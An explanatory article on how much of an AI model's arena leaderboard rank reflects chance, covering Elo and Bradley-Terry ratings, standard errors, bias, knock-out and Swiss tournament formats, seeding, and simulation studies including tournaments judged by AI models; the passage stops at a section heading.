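# How Much of an AI Model's Arena Rank Is Chance, and How Many Matches a Reliable Ranking Needs

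## How head-to-head results become a ranking

People who build, buy or write about language models often compare them by pitting two against each other many times and counting the wins. The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, a website launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. On 22 November 2026, its chat leaderboard ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a rating of 1,527 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520, based on 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

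By the formula behind such ratings, a 7-point lead means Carbon should win about 51 of every 100 votes against Argon. A fair coin lands heads at least 51 times in 46% of all runs of 100 tosses. Arena's ratings rest on thousands of votes per model, so this comparison overstates the role of chance, but a model with a narrow lead may still be ahead by luck rather than because it is better.

A match is one head-to-head comparison with one result, such as a chess game or a single vote. A series is several matches between the same two models that together decide which one advances in a tournament. A model's strength is its true tendency to win, which nobody can observe directly, and a rating is an estimate of strength computed from results. An upset is a match or series that the weaker model wins. If upsets never happened, one match per pair would be enough to rank any set of models correctly.

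### Brackets, leagues and votes

In a knock-out, the loser of each match or series leaves the tournament. Google held one in August 2025 to open Kaggle Game Arena, a platform on which AI models play strategy games against each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced it as a single-elimination chess exhibition between eight models. With eight entrants, the format is easy to follow and needs only seven series over three rounds, but it reveals little about the order below first place. Four of the eight are eliminated after one series each, and the second-strongest model may be among them if it met the strongest in the first round.

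Google based its official ranking on an all-play-all league, in which every model meets every other, rather than on the bracket. A field of n models contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so eight models make 28. Google announced more than a hundred matches for each pair, or over 2,800 games. A later statement from the organisers, which appears in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, lowered this to "40+ matches per pairing", or at least 1,120 games.

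The third format is the preference arena, where people judge the answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, asked people to compare answers rather than mark them out of ten because many thousands of strangers will never share one grading standard, but each can say which of two answers they like better. The visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models reply side by side. The visitor can then vote for one, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until a winner emerges. The models' names appear only after the vote, and the researchers filter out conversations in which a model or company name appears. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

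*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) published the first leaderboard in May 2023. It ranked nine models using 4,700 votes, and Vicuna-13B led the runner-up by 87 points.

With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs. Arena's 9.2 million votes average about a hundred per pair, but they are unevenly spread. Chiang and colleagues showed visitors more pairs of similar strength, since those are the hardest to separate, and a model removed from the site is never compared with models added later. Ranking all the models therefore means comparing some that have rarely or never been matched directly.

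### From wins to rating points

Rating points make that possible. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the scale for chess players. If one side leads the other by d points, its chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a tie counting as half a win. A few values show how flat the curve is near the middle:

| Lead in rating points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
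| 10 | 51.4% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |

When the lead is small, each extra point adds about a seventh of a percentage point to the chance of winning. Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. The blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces Arena's code, which uses the same base of 10 and scale of 400, so the table applies to Arena's scores as well as to chess ratings.

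A one-place lead on a leaderboard can reflect a large or a small difference in rating. Chessdom reported estimated human chess ratings of 1686 for OpenAI's o3, which won the 2025 exhibition, and 1395 for the runner-up, xAI's Grok 4. That 291-point gap gives o3 an expected score of 84% against Grok 4. In the software and IT services category, Arena (2026) rated Carbon one point above the second-place model, which corresponds to an expected score of 50.1%.

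The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. A rating of 1,527 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another rating, and ratings from two separate pools of players are not comparable.

Chess federations traditionally adjust a player's rating after each game or event, raising it when the player does better than the formula predicted and lowering it when the player does worse. Recent games therefore weigh more than old ones, which suits human players because their ability changes over time. A language model's ability stays the same unless its developer changes the model, so LMSYS, the research group behind the site, replaced this method with the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same win curve, but it considers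 all the results at once, ignores their order, and finds the ratings that make those results most probable. Statisticians usually write the curve with the number e in place of 10, as Chiang and colleagues do; one unit on their scale equals about 174 rating points.

The fit can predict results between two models that have never met. Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 matches, B beats model C in 60 of 100, and A and C never meet. A 60% share of wins corresponds to a lead of 70.44 points, so the fit puts A that far above B, and B that far above C. A therefore leads C by about 141 points, and the formula predicts that A would win 69% of matches between them.

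This method assumes that one number per model is enough to predict the results. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can reproduce all three results. The fit will still return ratings for these models, as a compromise between the results. LMSYS also had to assume that models stay the same, and warned that companies can change the models they host without notice.

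### Where luck enters

The result of a single vote between Carbon and Argon depends partly on chance. The prompt matters because one model might do better at repairing a spreadsheet formula and the other at writing a wedding toast. The replies also vary, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and normally draws from those probabilities at random. The same prompt can therefore produce a good answer now and a mediocre one a minute later. Finally, one voter may want three lines and another three pages, and which of them happens to vote has nothing to do with how strong the models are.

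Chance also affects the results of games, which have no voters. In chess, the result can depend on which model plays white and which opening is played, since a model may know some openings better than others. In poker, which Google named as one of the next games for its platform, the better player loses many hands to better cards.

Which opponents an entrant faces can affect its rank in all three formats. In a bracket, a mediocre entrant can reach the final if its half of the field is weak. A Bradley-Terry fit corrects for opponents' strength, but only as accurately as it can estimate that strength. In the first week of Chatbot Arena, Zheng and colleagues first paired models according to the ranking they expected, then switched to random pairing, and added one more model near the end, so the nine models on the first leaderboard had not faced the same opposition.

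The prompt, the models' random sampling and the voter all bring chance into a match, but the number of sources makes little difference to the arithmetic. If all three are fresh each time, a win-or-lose match is equivalent to a single toss of a coin with a fixed chance of heads. Matches that share a source of chance are less informative. A hundred chess games from one opening, or a hundred votes by one enthusiast, carry less information about general strength than a hundred unrelated ones, because the same opening or taste affects them all.

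### How large the luck is

A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads 50 times on average, but only 8% of such runs give exactly 50 heads. The count is typically off by about 5. This typical distance between an estimate and the true value, caused by limited data, is called the standard error. If a model's true win share is p and it plays n independent matches, the standard error of its observed win share is √(p(1−p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 100, that is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Roughly 95% of runs end within two standard errors of the true value, which for the coin means between 40 and 60 heads.

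A leaderboard has to work backward from the result to the unknown chance. Suppose someone tosses an unfamiliar coin 100 times and gets 55 heads. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of that result, from about 45% to about 65%. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not this one coin. If many people tossed their own coins and computed intervals this way, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the coin's true chance of heads. This interval includes 50%, so 55 heads is weak evidence that the coin is unfair.

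These margins are large in rating points. A 60% share corresponds to a lead of 70 points, so a hundred matches between two equally strong models can easily leave one of them 50 points ahead. The standard error falls only with the square root of the number of matches, so halving it takes four times as many matches and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. After 10,000 matches between equal models, the 95% interval still extends about one percentage point on each side, or 7 rating points, the same as Carbon's lead over Argon. Arena's published margins are of similar size. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, listed margins of ±10 points for Carbon and ±5 for Argon in its weekly table at the end of November, and treated gaps inside the margin as ties.

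Arena itself now prints a range of possible ranks beside each model's place, which it works out from all the models' intervals together.

### Chance and bias

The errors described so far are due to chance. They are as likely to raise a rating as to lower it, and they shrink as independent matches accumulate. Bias is an error that shifts a rating in the same direction every time, so more matches don't reduce it.

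Suppose the general public would like two models equally well, but the people who vote on a website prefer the chattier one 52% of the time. A hundred votes are too few to detect this preference. After a million votes, the standard error is down to 0.05 percentage points. The leaderboard then shows the chattier model 14 points ahead, with a margin of error of less than one point, even though the general public likes both models equally.

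More votes make a leaderboard more reliable, in the sense that collecting votes again would give nearly the same ratings, but they make it more representative only if they add people or prompts that the earlier votes missed. Advice to collect more data often blurs this distinction. Arena's *FAQ* says that additional votes make the leaderboard more "reliable and representative". In University of Michigan Engineering's *ai leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), the computer scientist Jason Mars said, "You need many, many games to know what the truth is." This is sound advice for reducing the effect of chance.

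Google favors games partly because they have a clear winner, whereas human judging introduces the "inherent subjectivity of human preferences". The quirks of individual voters are chance and average out over thousands of votes, but a taste that most voters share does not. Whether that shared taste counts as bias depends on what the reader wants the rating to measure. Chiang and colleagues define a model's true score by the votes that their platform's visitors would cast if every pair of models came up equally often. By that definition, a shared preference for chatty answers is not an error, but it becomes one when somebody reads the ranking as a list of the most accurate models or the best ones for a hospital.

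LMSYS ran into this difficulty in 2023 with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152. With a 49-point gap, the March version would be expected to win 57% of votes against the June version, and LMSYS judged the gap too large to be chance. Visitors might really have preferred the older model. The crowd, its prompts or its voting habits might also have changed around July, when the June version replaced the March one. Or the March version might have benefited from being removed before newer competitors arrived. More votes on the June version alone would have made its rating more precise but wouldn't have shown which explanation was right. LMSYS therefore put the March version back online, where the same visitors could compare it with the June version and the newer models. After 1,000 new votes, it was still doing well.

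## The probability that the strongest model wins a knock-out

In a knock-out, a single loss eliminates even the strongest model. How often that happens depends on the model's chance of winning each round and the number of rounds.

### From one match to a title

Each round halves the field, so a bracket of 2^k entrants has k rounds: three for eight models, six for 64. Suppose the strongest entrant wins any round with probability p, whoever it meets. It reaches the second round with probability p. In a fraction p of those cases it wins again, so it reaches the third round with probability p × p. Every further round multiplies the chance by p once more, which gives

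P(title) = p^k

If one of eight models in a knock-out is rated 100 points above the other seven, which are all equal, it wins any single match with probability 0.640. It therefore has a 64% chance of reaching the semi-finals, a 41% chance of reaching the final and a 26% chance of winning the title. If all eight were equal, each would have a 12.5% chance of winning. The strongest model is still the most likely champion, since each of the others has only a 10.5% chance, but it fails to win about three knock-outs in four.

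*The Predictive Power of Noisy Elimination Tournaments* (Ryvkin, 2005) uses "predictive power" to mean the probability that the strongest entrant wins the tournament. With eight entrants and one match per pairing, a 200-point lead over every other entrant gives a probability of 44%. Even a 400-point lead, enough to win ten matches in eleven on average, gives only 75%. A 7-point lead, like Carbon's over Argon on Arena, would give 13.3%, compared with 12.5% if the winner were drawn by lot.

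Doubling the field multiplies the strongest entrant's chance by p again. With 64 entrants, a model 100 points ahead of all the others wins 6.9% of brackets. This is lower than its chance among eight, but it is 4.4 times an equal share of the titles, up from 2.1 times. The weakest entrant's chance also shrinks with each doubling. *Scaling in Tournaments*, by Ben-Naim, Redner and Vazquez, assumes that the weaker side wins every match with the same probability q, so the weakest entrant takes the title with probability q^k. If q is 0.36, the weakest entrant wins 4.7% of brackets of eight and about one in 460 brackets of 64.

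Real opponents differ in strength, so p changes from round to round. Ryvkin accounts for this by working forward through the bracket, multiplying each possible next opponent's chance of reaching the round by the model's chance of beating it. The sum of these products is the model's chance of winning that round if it gets there. When all the opponents are equally strong, the sum is p.

### Longer series

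Organizers can raise p by having the two models play a series in each round. In a best-of-n series, with n odd, the first model to win (n+1)/2 matches advances. The chance of winning is easiest to find by imagining that the models always play all n matches, even after one of them has clinched the series. The extra matches can't change who holds the majority. The series therefore goes to whichever model wins more than half of n matches, and the binomial formula gives the probability:

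P(series) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1−p)^(n−j), summed from j = (n+1)/2 to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to arrange j wins among n matches. For a best of seven with p = 0.640, the chances of exactly four, five, six and seven wins are 27.4%, 29.2%, 17.3% and 4.4%, which add up to a 78.3% chance of winning the round. The chance of winning three such rounds is 0.783³, or 48%.

| Series length | Strongest wins a round | Strongest wins the title | Most matches in the bracket |
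|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 26.2% | 7 |
| 3 | 70.5% | 35.0% | 21 |
| 5 | 74.9% | 42.1% | 35 |
| 7 | 78.3% | 48.1% | 49 |
| 21 | 90.8% | 74.8% | 147 |
| 39 | 96.4% | 89.5% | 273 |
| 41 | 96.7% | 90.5% | 287 |

Even with best-of-seven series, the strongest model wins the title slightly less than half the time. A 90% chance of the title requires a 96.5% chance of winning each of the three rounds, because 0.965³ is about 0.9. This takes a best-of-41 series, since a best-of-39 falls just short. With single matches, the strongest model would need a lead of about 580 points to have the same chance.

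Organizers can make the strongest model somewhat more likely to win, without adding matches, by playing shorter series in the first round and longer ones in the final. An eight-model bracket has four series in the first round but only one in the final, so lengthening the final adds fewer matches than lengthening the first round. Best of five in the first round, best of seven in the semifinals and best of 15 in the final take at most 49 matches, the same as best of seven throughout, but raise the strongest model's chance of winning from 48% to 51%. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) builds an algorithm on this idea. The algorithm finds an entrant close to the best, with whatever reliability the user chooses, and the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of entrants. No method can improve on that number by more than a constant factor.

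All these figures assume independent matches. If two chess models replayed the same game seven times, the stronger model's chance of winning the round would stay at 64%.

### Working back from the champion

A spectator sees only who won. If all eight models seemed equally likely to be the strongest beforehand, the probability that the champion is the strongest model is 26% with single matches and 48% with best-of-seven series. These equal the probabilities that the strongest model wins, because both describe the same set of brackets.

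The probability that the winner is the strongest model also depends on earlier evidence. Suppose previous tests gave one model a 50% chance of being the strongest, with the other seven sharing the rest equally, and that model then wins a randomly drawn bracket of single matches. Its chance of winning was 26.2% if it is the strongest and 10.5% if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is the strongest rises to 0.262 / (0.262 + 0.105), or 71%. With best-of-seven series, it would rise to 87%. A model that started at 2% would reach only 5% by winning the single-match bracket, so a surprise winner is still probably not the strongest model.

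The score of a series also affects how likely it is that the stronger model advanced. Suppose one of two models is 100 points stronger, and so wins 64% of their matches, but we don't know which one it is. Each win multiplies the odds that a model is the stronger one by 0.64/0.36, or 1.78, and each loss divides them by the same amount, so only the difference between wins and losses counts. A 4–3 result therefore gives a 64% chance that the stronger model advanced, the same as after a single match. A 4–0 result multiplies the odds by 1.78 four times, to about ten to one, or 91%.

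That calculation takes the 100-point gap as given. If the gap is unknown too, a 4–0 result is much weaker evidence than it looks. The usual standard error formula is useless here because it gives an error of zero when the observed win share is 100%. The lower limit of an exact 95% interval is the true win rate x at which four straight wins would have a 2.5% chance. Solving x⁴ = 0.025 gives x = 0.398, so the interval runs from about 40% to 100%. The model that won every match could be up to about 70 points weaker than its opponent, or stronger by any amount.

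Sweeps are also fairly common. Two equal models produce a 4–0 result, one way or the other, in one series out of eight. If all eight entrants were equal, 61% of best-of-seven brackets would contain at least one sweep, so the most one-sided series, picked out afterwards, is likely to look impressive even when the models are equal.

### Why lower places mean less

Suppose now that upsets never happen, so the strongest model always wins the title. In an unseeded draw, the second strongest is equally likely to be in any of the seven places the strongest model doesn't occupy. Four of those are in the other half of the bracket, so it reaches the final with probability 4/7. It loses to the strongest model in the semifinal with probability 2/7 and in the first round with probability 1/7.

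When the second strongest model misses the final, a weaker model takes second place. The third strongest does so in 29% of all draws, the fourth in 11% and the fifth in 3%. The chance that the best two models reach the final and the next two lose in the semifinals is only 15%.

Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, noticed the problem with knock-outs at a lawn tennis tournament, where a player who had lost early watched a worse player collect the second prize. In *The True Method of Assigning Prizes* (1883), he calculated that the second best of 32 players has a 16/31 chance of winning second prize. He compared this to making the runner-up in a rifle competition draw a counter from a bag of 16 white and 15 black ones, and awarding the prize only if the counter was white. The odds against the best four players all receiving the prizes they deserve are 12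 to 1.

He proposed letting losers play on until three others had proved superior, either by beating them or by beating someone who had. This removes the luck of the draw, but it assumes the better player wins every match. If a weak model upsets a strong one, every model that then beats the weak one also counts as superior to the strong one.

### Seeding

The more common remedy is seeding, in which the organizer places entrants in the bracket by an earlier ranking. *Tournament design* (Devriesere, Csató and Goossens, 2024) describes the standard bracket for eight entrants. Seed 1 plays seed 8 and seed 4 plays seed 5 in one half, while 2 plays 7 and 3 plays 6 in the other. If the ranking is right and there are no upsets, the top four reach the semifinals and the top two meet in the final.

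In the eight-model example, seeding can't help the strongest model because its seven opponents are equally strong. Suppose instead that one of the seven is rated 50 points above the other six, halfway between them and the strongest. With single matches and a random draw, the strongest model wins 24.8% of brackets. Placing the top two in opposite halves of the bracket raises this to 25.3%, and the second strongest's chance of reaching the final from 30% to 33%.

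The gain is small because the matches are unpredictable. Ryvkin computed the strongest entrant's chance of winning under all 315 distinct draws for eight entrants, at several levels of luck. The draw mattered most when the random variation in performance was about as large as the differences in ability. It made little difference when luck was slight, because the strongest entrant won from any position in the draw, or when luck far outweighed ability.

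In Ryvkin's calculations, the draw that helped the strongest player most put it in the same half as the three weakest and left numbers two to five to eliminate each other. That draw suits an organizer who cares only about first place, but it disadvantages everyone else. Another draw can also be better, depending on the win probabilities. According to Devriesere and colleagues, Horen and Riezman found in 1985 that any of eight draws can be optimal.

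The standard arrangement can even favor the second-strongest entrant over the strongest. Fried (2024) notes in *On Tournament Design* that the standard eight-team bracket is not "ordered", meaning that it doesn't guarantee stronger teams a better chance of the title. Suppose the top two models have ratings of 205 and 200, the next three have 100 and the last three have 0. The top seed's semifinal opponent is always rated 100, because seeds four and five play each other. The second seed sometimes faces a 0-rated model instead, because seed six can beat seed three. With single matches, the second seed reaches the final 52% of the time and wins the title 30.0% of the time, compared with 49% and 29.6% for the top seed.

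These problems arise even when the organizer knows the true order. In practice, seeding depends on earlier ratings, so any error in those ratings affects the bracket. Suppose the organizer mistakes a mediocre model for the second best and places it in the half opposite the strongest, leaving six places, three of them in the strongest model's half. If the real second best is assigned one of the six at random, its chance of reaching the final is one in two if the stronger model wins every match. With no seeding, the chance would be four in seven. A newly released model's seed is especially unreliable because the model has played few matches.

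Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2021), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, simulated 32-player tournaments and concluded that seeding adds little accuracy unless the organizer has an unrealistically good estimate of the true ranking. An organizer who trusts the ratings too much may also choose the wrong draw. *Robust Draws in Balanced Knockout Tournaments* (2016) gives examples in which a draw slightly worse than optimal under the assumed win probabilities is more robust to small errors in them than every optimal draw.

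### Bounds for random draws

When all the entrants differ in strength, computing an entrant's exact chance of winning a knock-out means accounting for every possible path through the bracket. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (Adler, Cao and colleagues, 2016) proves bounds on this chance that are much easier to compute. It gives each entrant a positive value v and assumes that i beats j with probability v_i / (v_i + v_j). This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with v equal to 10 raised to the power of the rating divided by 400. The organizer pairs the remaining entrants at random in every round.

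The strongest entrant's chance of the title is then at least its share of the total:

P(title) ≥ v₁ / (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_n)

In the original example, the strongest model has a value of 1.78 and each of the other seven has 1, so the lower bound is 1.78/8.78, or 20.3%. The proof tracks the strongest model's share of the total value among the survivors, which counts as zero once that model has lost. Adler and colleagues show that the expected share never falls from one round to the next. After the final, the share is 1 if the strongest model has won and 0 if it hasn't, so the expected share equals the model's probability of winning the knock-out. That probability is therefore at least the model's initial share.

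The upper bound uses the entrant's average chance of beating an opponent picked at random from the field. With 2^k entrants, if that average is above one half, the probability of winning the knock-out is at most the average to the power k. The true probability can be lower because later opponents have won their own matches and so tend to be stronger than average. When all the opponents are equal, the bound is exact, at 26.2%. With one rival raised by 50 points, the bounds are 19.5% and 25.0%, and the true probability is 24.8%. The bounds hold only for random draws, and seeding raises the probability to 25.3%, above the upper bound.

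Adler and colleagues also compared ways of scheduling the rounds when one entrant is stronger than the others, which are all equal. The strongest entrant has its best chance in the ordinary bracket, where all eight play in the first round. Its chance is lowest when each round is a single match between two randomly chosen survivors, which would reduce it from 26.2% to 24.5% in the example. Under any of these schedules, an entrant with a less than even chance against a random opponent has less than a 1 in n chance of winning a tournament of n entrants. A below-average model therefore has less than a 12.5% chance in a random bracket of eight, although several such models together may well be more likely than the strongest model to produce the champion.

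## Simulations of which tournament format recovers the true order

Multiplying win probabilities round by round gives an entrant's chance of winning a knock-out. An all-play-all league has no comparable shortcut, because first place depends on every match. Eight entrants play 28 matches, which have 2^28, or about 268 million, possible outcomes. For 32 entrants, the number of outcomes has 150 digits.

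Nobody knows the true order of the entrants in a real tournament, so researchers use simulations. They give every entrant a true strength and convert the differences into win probabilities. A program then decides each match by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. If the stronger entrant's chance of winning is 0.64, it wins when the number is below 0.64. After the last match, the program compares the final order with the true one. It repeats the tournament thousands of times, and the share of runs that the strongest entrant wins estimates the format's predictive power. After 10,000 runs, the standard error of that estimate is at most half a percentage point.

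### Field size and the spread of ability

Ryvkin and Ortmann (2006), in *Three Prominent Tournament Formats*, compared the knock-out and the all-play-all league with a simple contest, in which everyone performs once and the best performance wins. In their model, a performance is the entrant's ability plus a random amount that is fresh every time. The random amounts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the noise level, so the chance that entrant i beats entrant j is

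P(i beats j) = Φ((x_i − x_j) / (σ√2))

In this formula, x_i and x_j are the two abilities, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula includes √2 because both performances vary. Ryvkin and Ortmann also drew the abilities at random, from distributions with a standard deviation of 1. When σ is also 1, an entrant one unit better than its opponent wins 76% of the time, the same rate as an entrant with a lead of 200 rating points.

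The simulations used three distributions of ability. The uniform distribution spreads abilities evenly between two limits, the normal distribution puts most entrants near the middle, and the Pareto distribution has a long upper tail, so a few entrants are far better than the rest. The table gives predictive power at σ = 1, with the knock-out first and the league second.

| Entrants | Matches | Uniform | Normal | Pareto |
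|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 / 6 | 60% / 59% | 60% / 60% | 51% / 51% |
| 8 | 7 / 28 | 45% / 49% | 50% / 55% | 49% / 56% |
| 16 | 15 / 120 | 31% / 40% | 42% / 55% | 54% / 68% |
| 128 | 127 / 8,128 | 8% / 19% | 30% / 68% | 73% / 85% |

The simple contest did worse than the knock-out in every row, with 46% for eight normally distributed entrants. The choice of format, like the bracket draw, matters most at intermediate noise levels such as this one.

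With four entrants, the league takes twice as many matches as the knock-out and gains nothing. To see how this can happen, suppose one entrant beats each of three equal rivals with probability p, so that it wins a knock-out with probability p². In a league, it wins the title outright if it wins all three matches (probability p³). If it loses exactly one (probability 3p²(1−p)), it may share first place or finish behind the rival that beat it. Averaged over the other results, with ties broken by lot, it then takes the title one time in three. With two losses it can't win. Its total chance is therefore p³ + p²(1−p) = p², the same as in the knock-out. The strongest entrant can lose a match and still win the league, but it has to play three rivals instead of at most two.

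With eight entrants whose abilities are normally distributed, a league takes 21 more matches than a knockout and raises predictive power from 50% to 55%. Ryvkin and Ortmann weigh such gains against the cost of the matches. Ignoring the cost of time, the extra matches are worthwhile here only if each costs less than about 0.25% of the value of finding the best entrant.

Adding entrants usually lowers predictive power, because more opponents might beat the strongest one. However, it also changes how far ahead the strongest entrant is likely to be. Under the uniform distribution, more entrants share the same range, so the average gap between the top two shrinks from 0.38 units with eight entrants to 0.03 with 128. Under the normal distribution it shrinks from 0.57 to about 0.35. Under the Pareto distribution it grows from 1.0 to 2.7, because a larger field is more likely to include an exceptionally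 strong entrant. The knock-out's predictive power therefore keeps falling under the uniform and normal distributions, but under the Pareto it falls to 49% and then rises to 73%.

The league's predictive power recovers even under the normal distribution, where the gap shrinks. Each of 128 entrants plays 127 matches, so the strongest can lose several and still finish first, while a knock-out champion has to win seven in a row. In very large leagues, a little more luck can help the strongest entrant at some noise levels. Ryvkin and Ortmann attribute this to its closest rivals then taking more points from one another than from it.

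### Spending matches on the right pairs

Predictive power concerns only first place. Sziklai and colleagues also measured how well each format ordered all 32 players. They counted a ranking error for every pair in which the weaker player finished above the stronger one. There are 496 pairs, and a random order gets half of them wrong on average.

The simulations used six sets of win probabilities, with a million runs for each set. Three sets were invented, and in these the better player's chance of winning rose in proportion to the difference in true rank. In the most random of them, the best player beat the worst only 81% of the time. In the least random, the best player beat the second best 60% of the time and never lost to anyone below fifth. The other three sets came from the Elo ratings of real entrants in a chess World Cup, a season of football's Champions League and a tennis tournament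 in Monte Carlo.

A knock-out bracket of 32 players takes 31 matches but leaves most of the order undecided, so in these simulations the losers played on for the lower places. Each player therefore played five matches, for a total of 80. A tripled knock-out, with three matches per pairing instead of one, took 240 matches, and a full league took 496. Sziklai and colleagues found that the tripled knock-out ranked the players poorly for the number of matches it used.

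Longer series are a poor use of matches here. A best-of-three series raises a 55% chance of winning only to 57.5%, so results between closely matched players are still nearly coin tosses. Longer series also can't correct errors caused by the draw. Under these rules, a first-round loser can finish no higher than 17th, so if the best two players meet in the first round, the second best ends up at least 15 places too low even when there are no upsets.

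The Swiss system avoids this. Nobody leaves the tournament, and in each round the organizer pairs players with similar records who haven't met before. With eight players, the four winners of the first round play each other in the second, and so do the four losers. In the third, the two players with two wins meet, the two with none meet, and the four with one win play among themselves. One player finishes with three wins, three with two, three with one and one with none. The usual tie-break ranks tied players by the sum of their opponents' scores, which favors those who had a harder schedule. The event takes 12 matches, compared with seven for a bracket and 28 for a league.

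Five Swiss rounds for 32 players take 80 matches, the same number as the knock-out with places played off. Sziklai and colleagues found that the Swiss order had fewer errors than the knock-out order in 56% of simulations with the chess ratings, 67% with football and 71% with tennis. With the invented probabilities, the figure ranged from 64% to 94%. In a Swiss tournament, a player who loses early can still recover, and most matches are between players whose order is still in doubt.

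The advantage largely disappears if only the winner matters. The Swiss system, the knock-out and "draw and process", a croquet format that combines two knock-outs with different draws, then perform about equally well. Playing more matches doesn't always help find the best player. Under the least random probabilities, the full league was surprisingly weak at this. Of the best player's 31 matches, 27 were certain wins, which didn't help distinguish it from its closest rivals because they also won nearly all of theirs. The other four were against the players ranked second to fifth, and it won all four only 30% of the time.

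An organizer can choose any number of Swiss rounds, from a few up to a full league. In *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system*, Csató and Sziklai (2026) simulated 32 chess teams playing between three and 12 rounds and found that the order became more accurate as rounds were added. In each round, paired teams played a series of four games. Ranking teams by games won, instead of by series won, gave the best compromise between accuracy and keeping the title open until the last round. Counting only series discards information because it treats a 4–0 win and a 2.5–1.5 win as equal. *Improving Ranking Quality and Fairness in Swiss-System Chess Tournaments* (2021) simulated 32 players over seven rounds and found large differences in accuracy between pairing rules.

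Researchers who rank language models have adopted the Swiss system to save comparisons. *HumorRank* (2026) had AI judges compare humorous texts by nine models. With a full league of 36 comparisons per prompt, the orders produced by two different judges disagreed on an average of two of the 36 pairs of models. They disagreed on 2.5 pairs with three Swiss rounds, or 12 comparisons, and on 3.5 with eight comparisons. *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks models on their skill as therapists, reports that four Swiss rounds gave nearly the same order as a full league at about half the cost. Both results show that the Swiss system closely reproduces the order from a full league, but not how close either order is to the true one, since two judges may share a bias.

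### Brackets with AI judges

Developers also hold tournaments between pieces of text, with an AI model judging each match. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such tournaments to train an AI agent that plans trips. The agent wrote eight answers to each request, a tournament ranked them, and the training rewarded the agent for answers that ranked high. The researchers trained the agent with five different tournament formats and measured how often its answers then beat a fixed set of reference answers.

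| Format | Comparisons per request | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| All-play-all | 28 | 32.9% |
| Seeded knock-out | 14 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Swiss, three rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
| Each answer against one reference | 7 | 27.8% |

In double elimination, an entrant leaves after two losses instead of one. The seeded knock-out used seven of its 14 comparisons for seeding, by matching every other answer against one that the agent had written without random sampling. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this format is nearly as good as the league with half as many comparisons. The test had 250 requests, so the standard error of each win rate is about three percentage points if each request counts as one independent match. That is far more than the 0.4 points between the top two formats, and it means the Swiss system's low place is only weak evidence against that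 system. The win rate also measures the tournament's accuracy only indirectly, because it depends on how well the agent learned as well as how accurately the tournament ranked its answers.

*BracketRank* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks harder to reconcile with the simulations. Its system sorts 100 documents from a search engine by relevance to a query. GPT-4 first ranks the documents in groups of up to 20. The top half of each group enters one bracket, and the bottom half enters another. In each match, GPT-4 ranks the documents from two groups together, and the better half advances.

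On 43 queries, single elimination scored 75.1 out of 100 for the quality of its first ten results. An all-play-all version scored 66.5, despite making more comparisons. Abdallah and colleagues attribute the lower score to noise from excessive comparisons. They also prefer single to double elimination, but the two scored nearly the same, 77.4 and 77.2, when averaged over the first one, five and ten results.

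Extra results can't make the best attainable ranking worse, because anyone who has the results of a full league can ignore those that a bracket wouldn't have used. They can, however, make a particular scoring rule less accurate, as the certain wins did in the 32-player league. In *BracketRank*, the scoring rule changed along with the number of comparisons. The entrants in its league were groups of documents, and a document's final place depended partly on its group's wins and losses, so a relevant document could be ranked lower because its group was weak. In the bracket, GPT-4 ranked the individual documents again at every stage. The simulations concern single entrants, each with its own record, so the two findings don't conflict.

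*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the simulations, because the correct answers were known. The entrants were eight answers that GPT-5.2 wrote to each of 300 problems about legal chess moves, and five AI judges, each with a different criterion, voted on every match. At least one answer was right in 240 of the problems, so no format could score above 80%. The knock-out picked a right answer in 70% of the 300 problems, the Swiss system in 70.3%, double elimination in 72.3% and the full league in 75.7%. The knock-out therefore missed 30 of the 240 problems that had a right answer, and the league missed 13.

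This order fits the theory, although the smaller differences may be luck. On a second task, finding strong chess moves, double elimination did better than single elimination when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but worse when GPT-5.2 did.

More comparisons help only if they add new information. When Guan and Du replaced the five judges' criteria with one general question about which answer was better, the knock-out found a right answer in 59.3% of the chess problems. Asking that question five times in each match raised the figure only to 61.7%, probably because a judge that gets a position wrong once is likely to get it wrong again.

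*Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) found that the benefit of extra comparisons can depend on the task. AI judges scored answers in a knockout tournament, and each answer's scores were averaged over all its matches. For university exam answers, the correlation with human graders was 0.56 among answers that survived the first round and 0.48 among those eliminated. For translations, it was 0.15 among survivors and 0.23 among those eliminated. Survivors may be more alike in quality, which tends to lower a correlation, so the translation result doesn't prove that the extra comparisons did harm.

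### The win probabilities are an assumption

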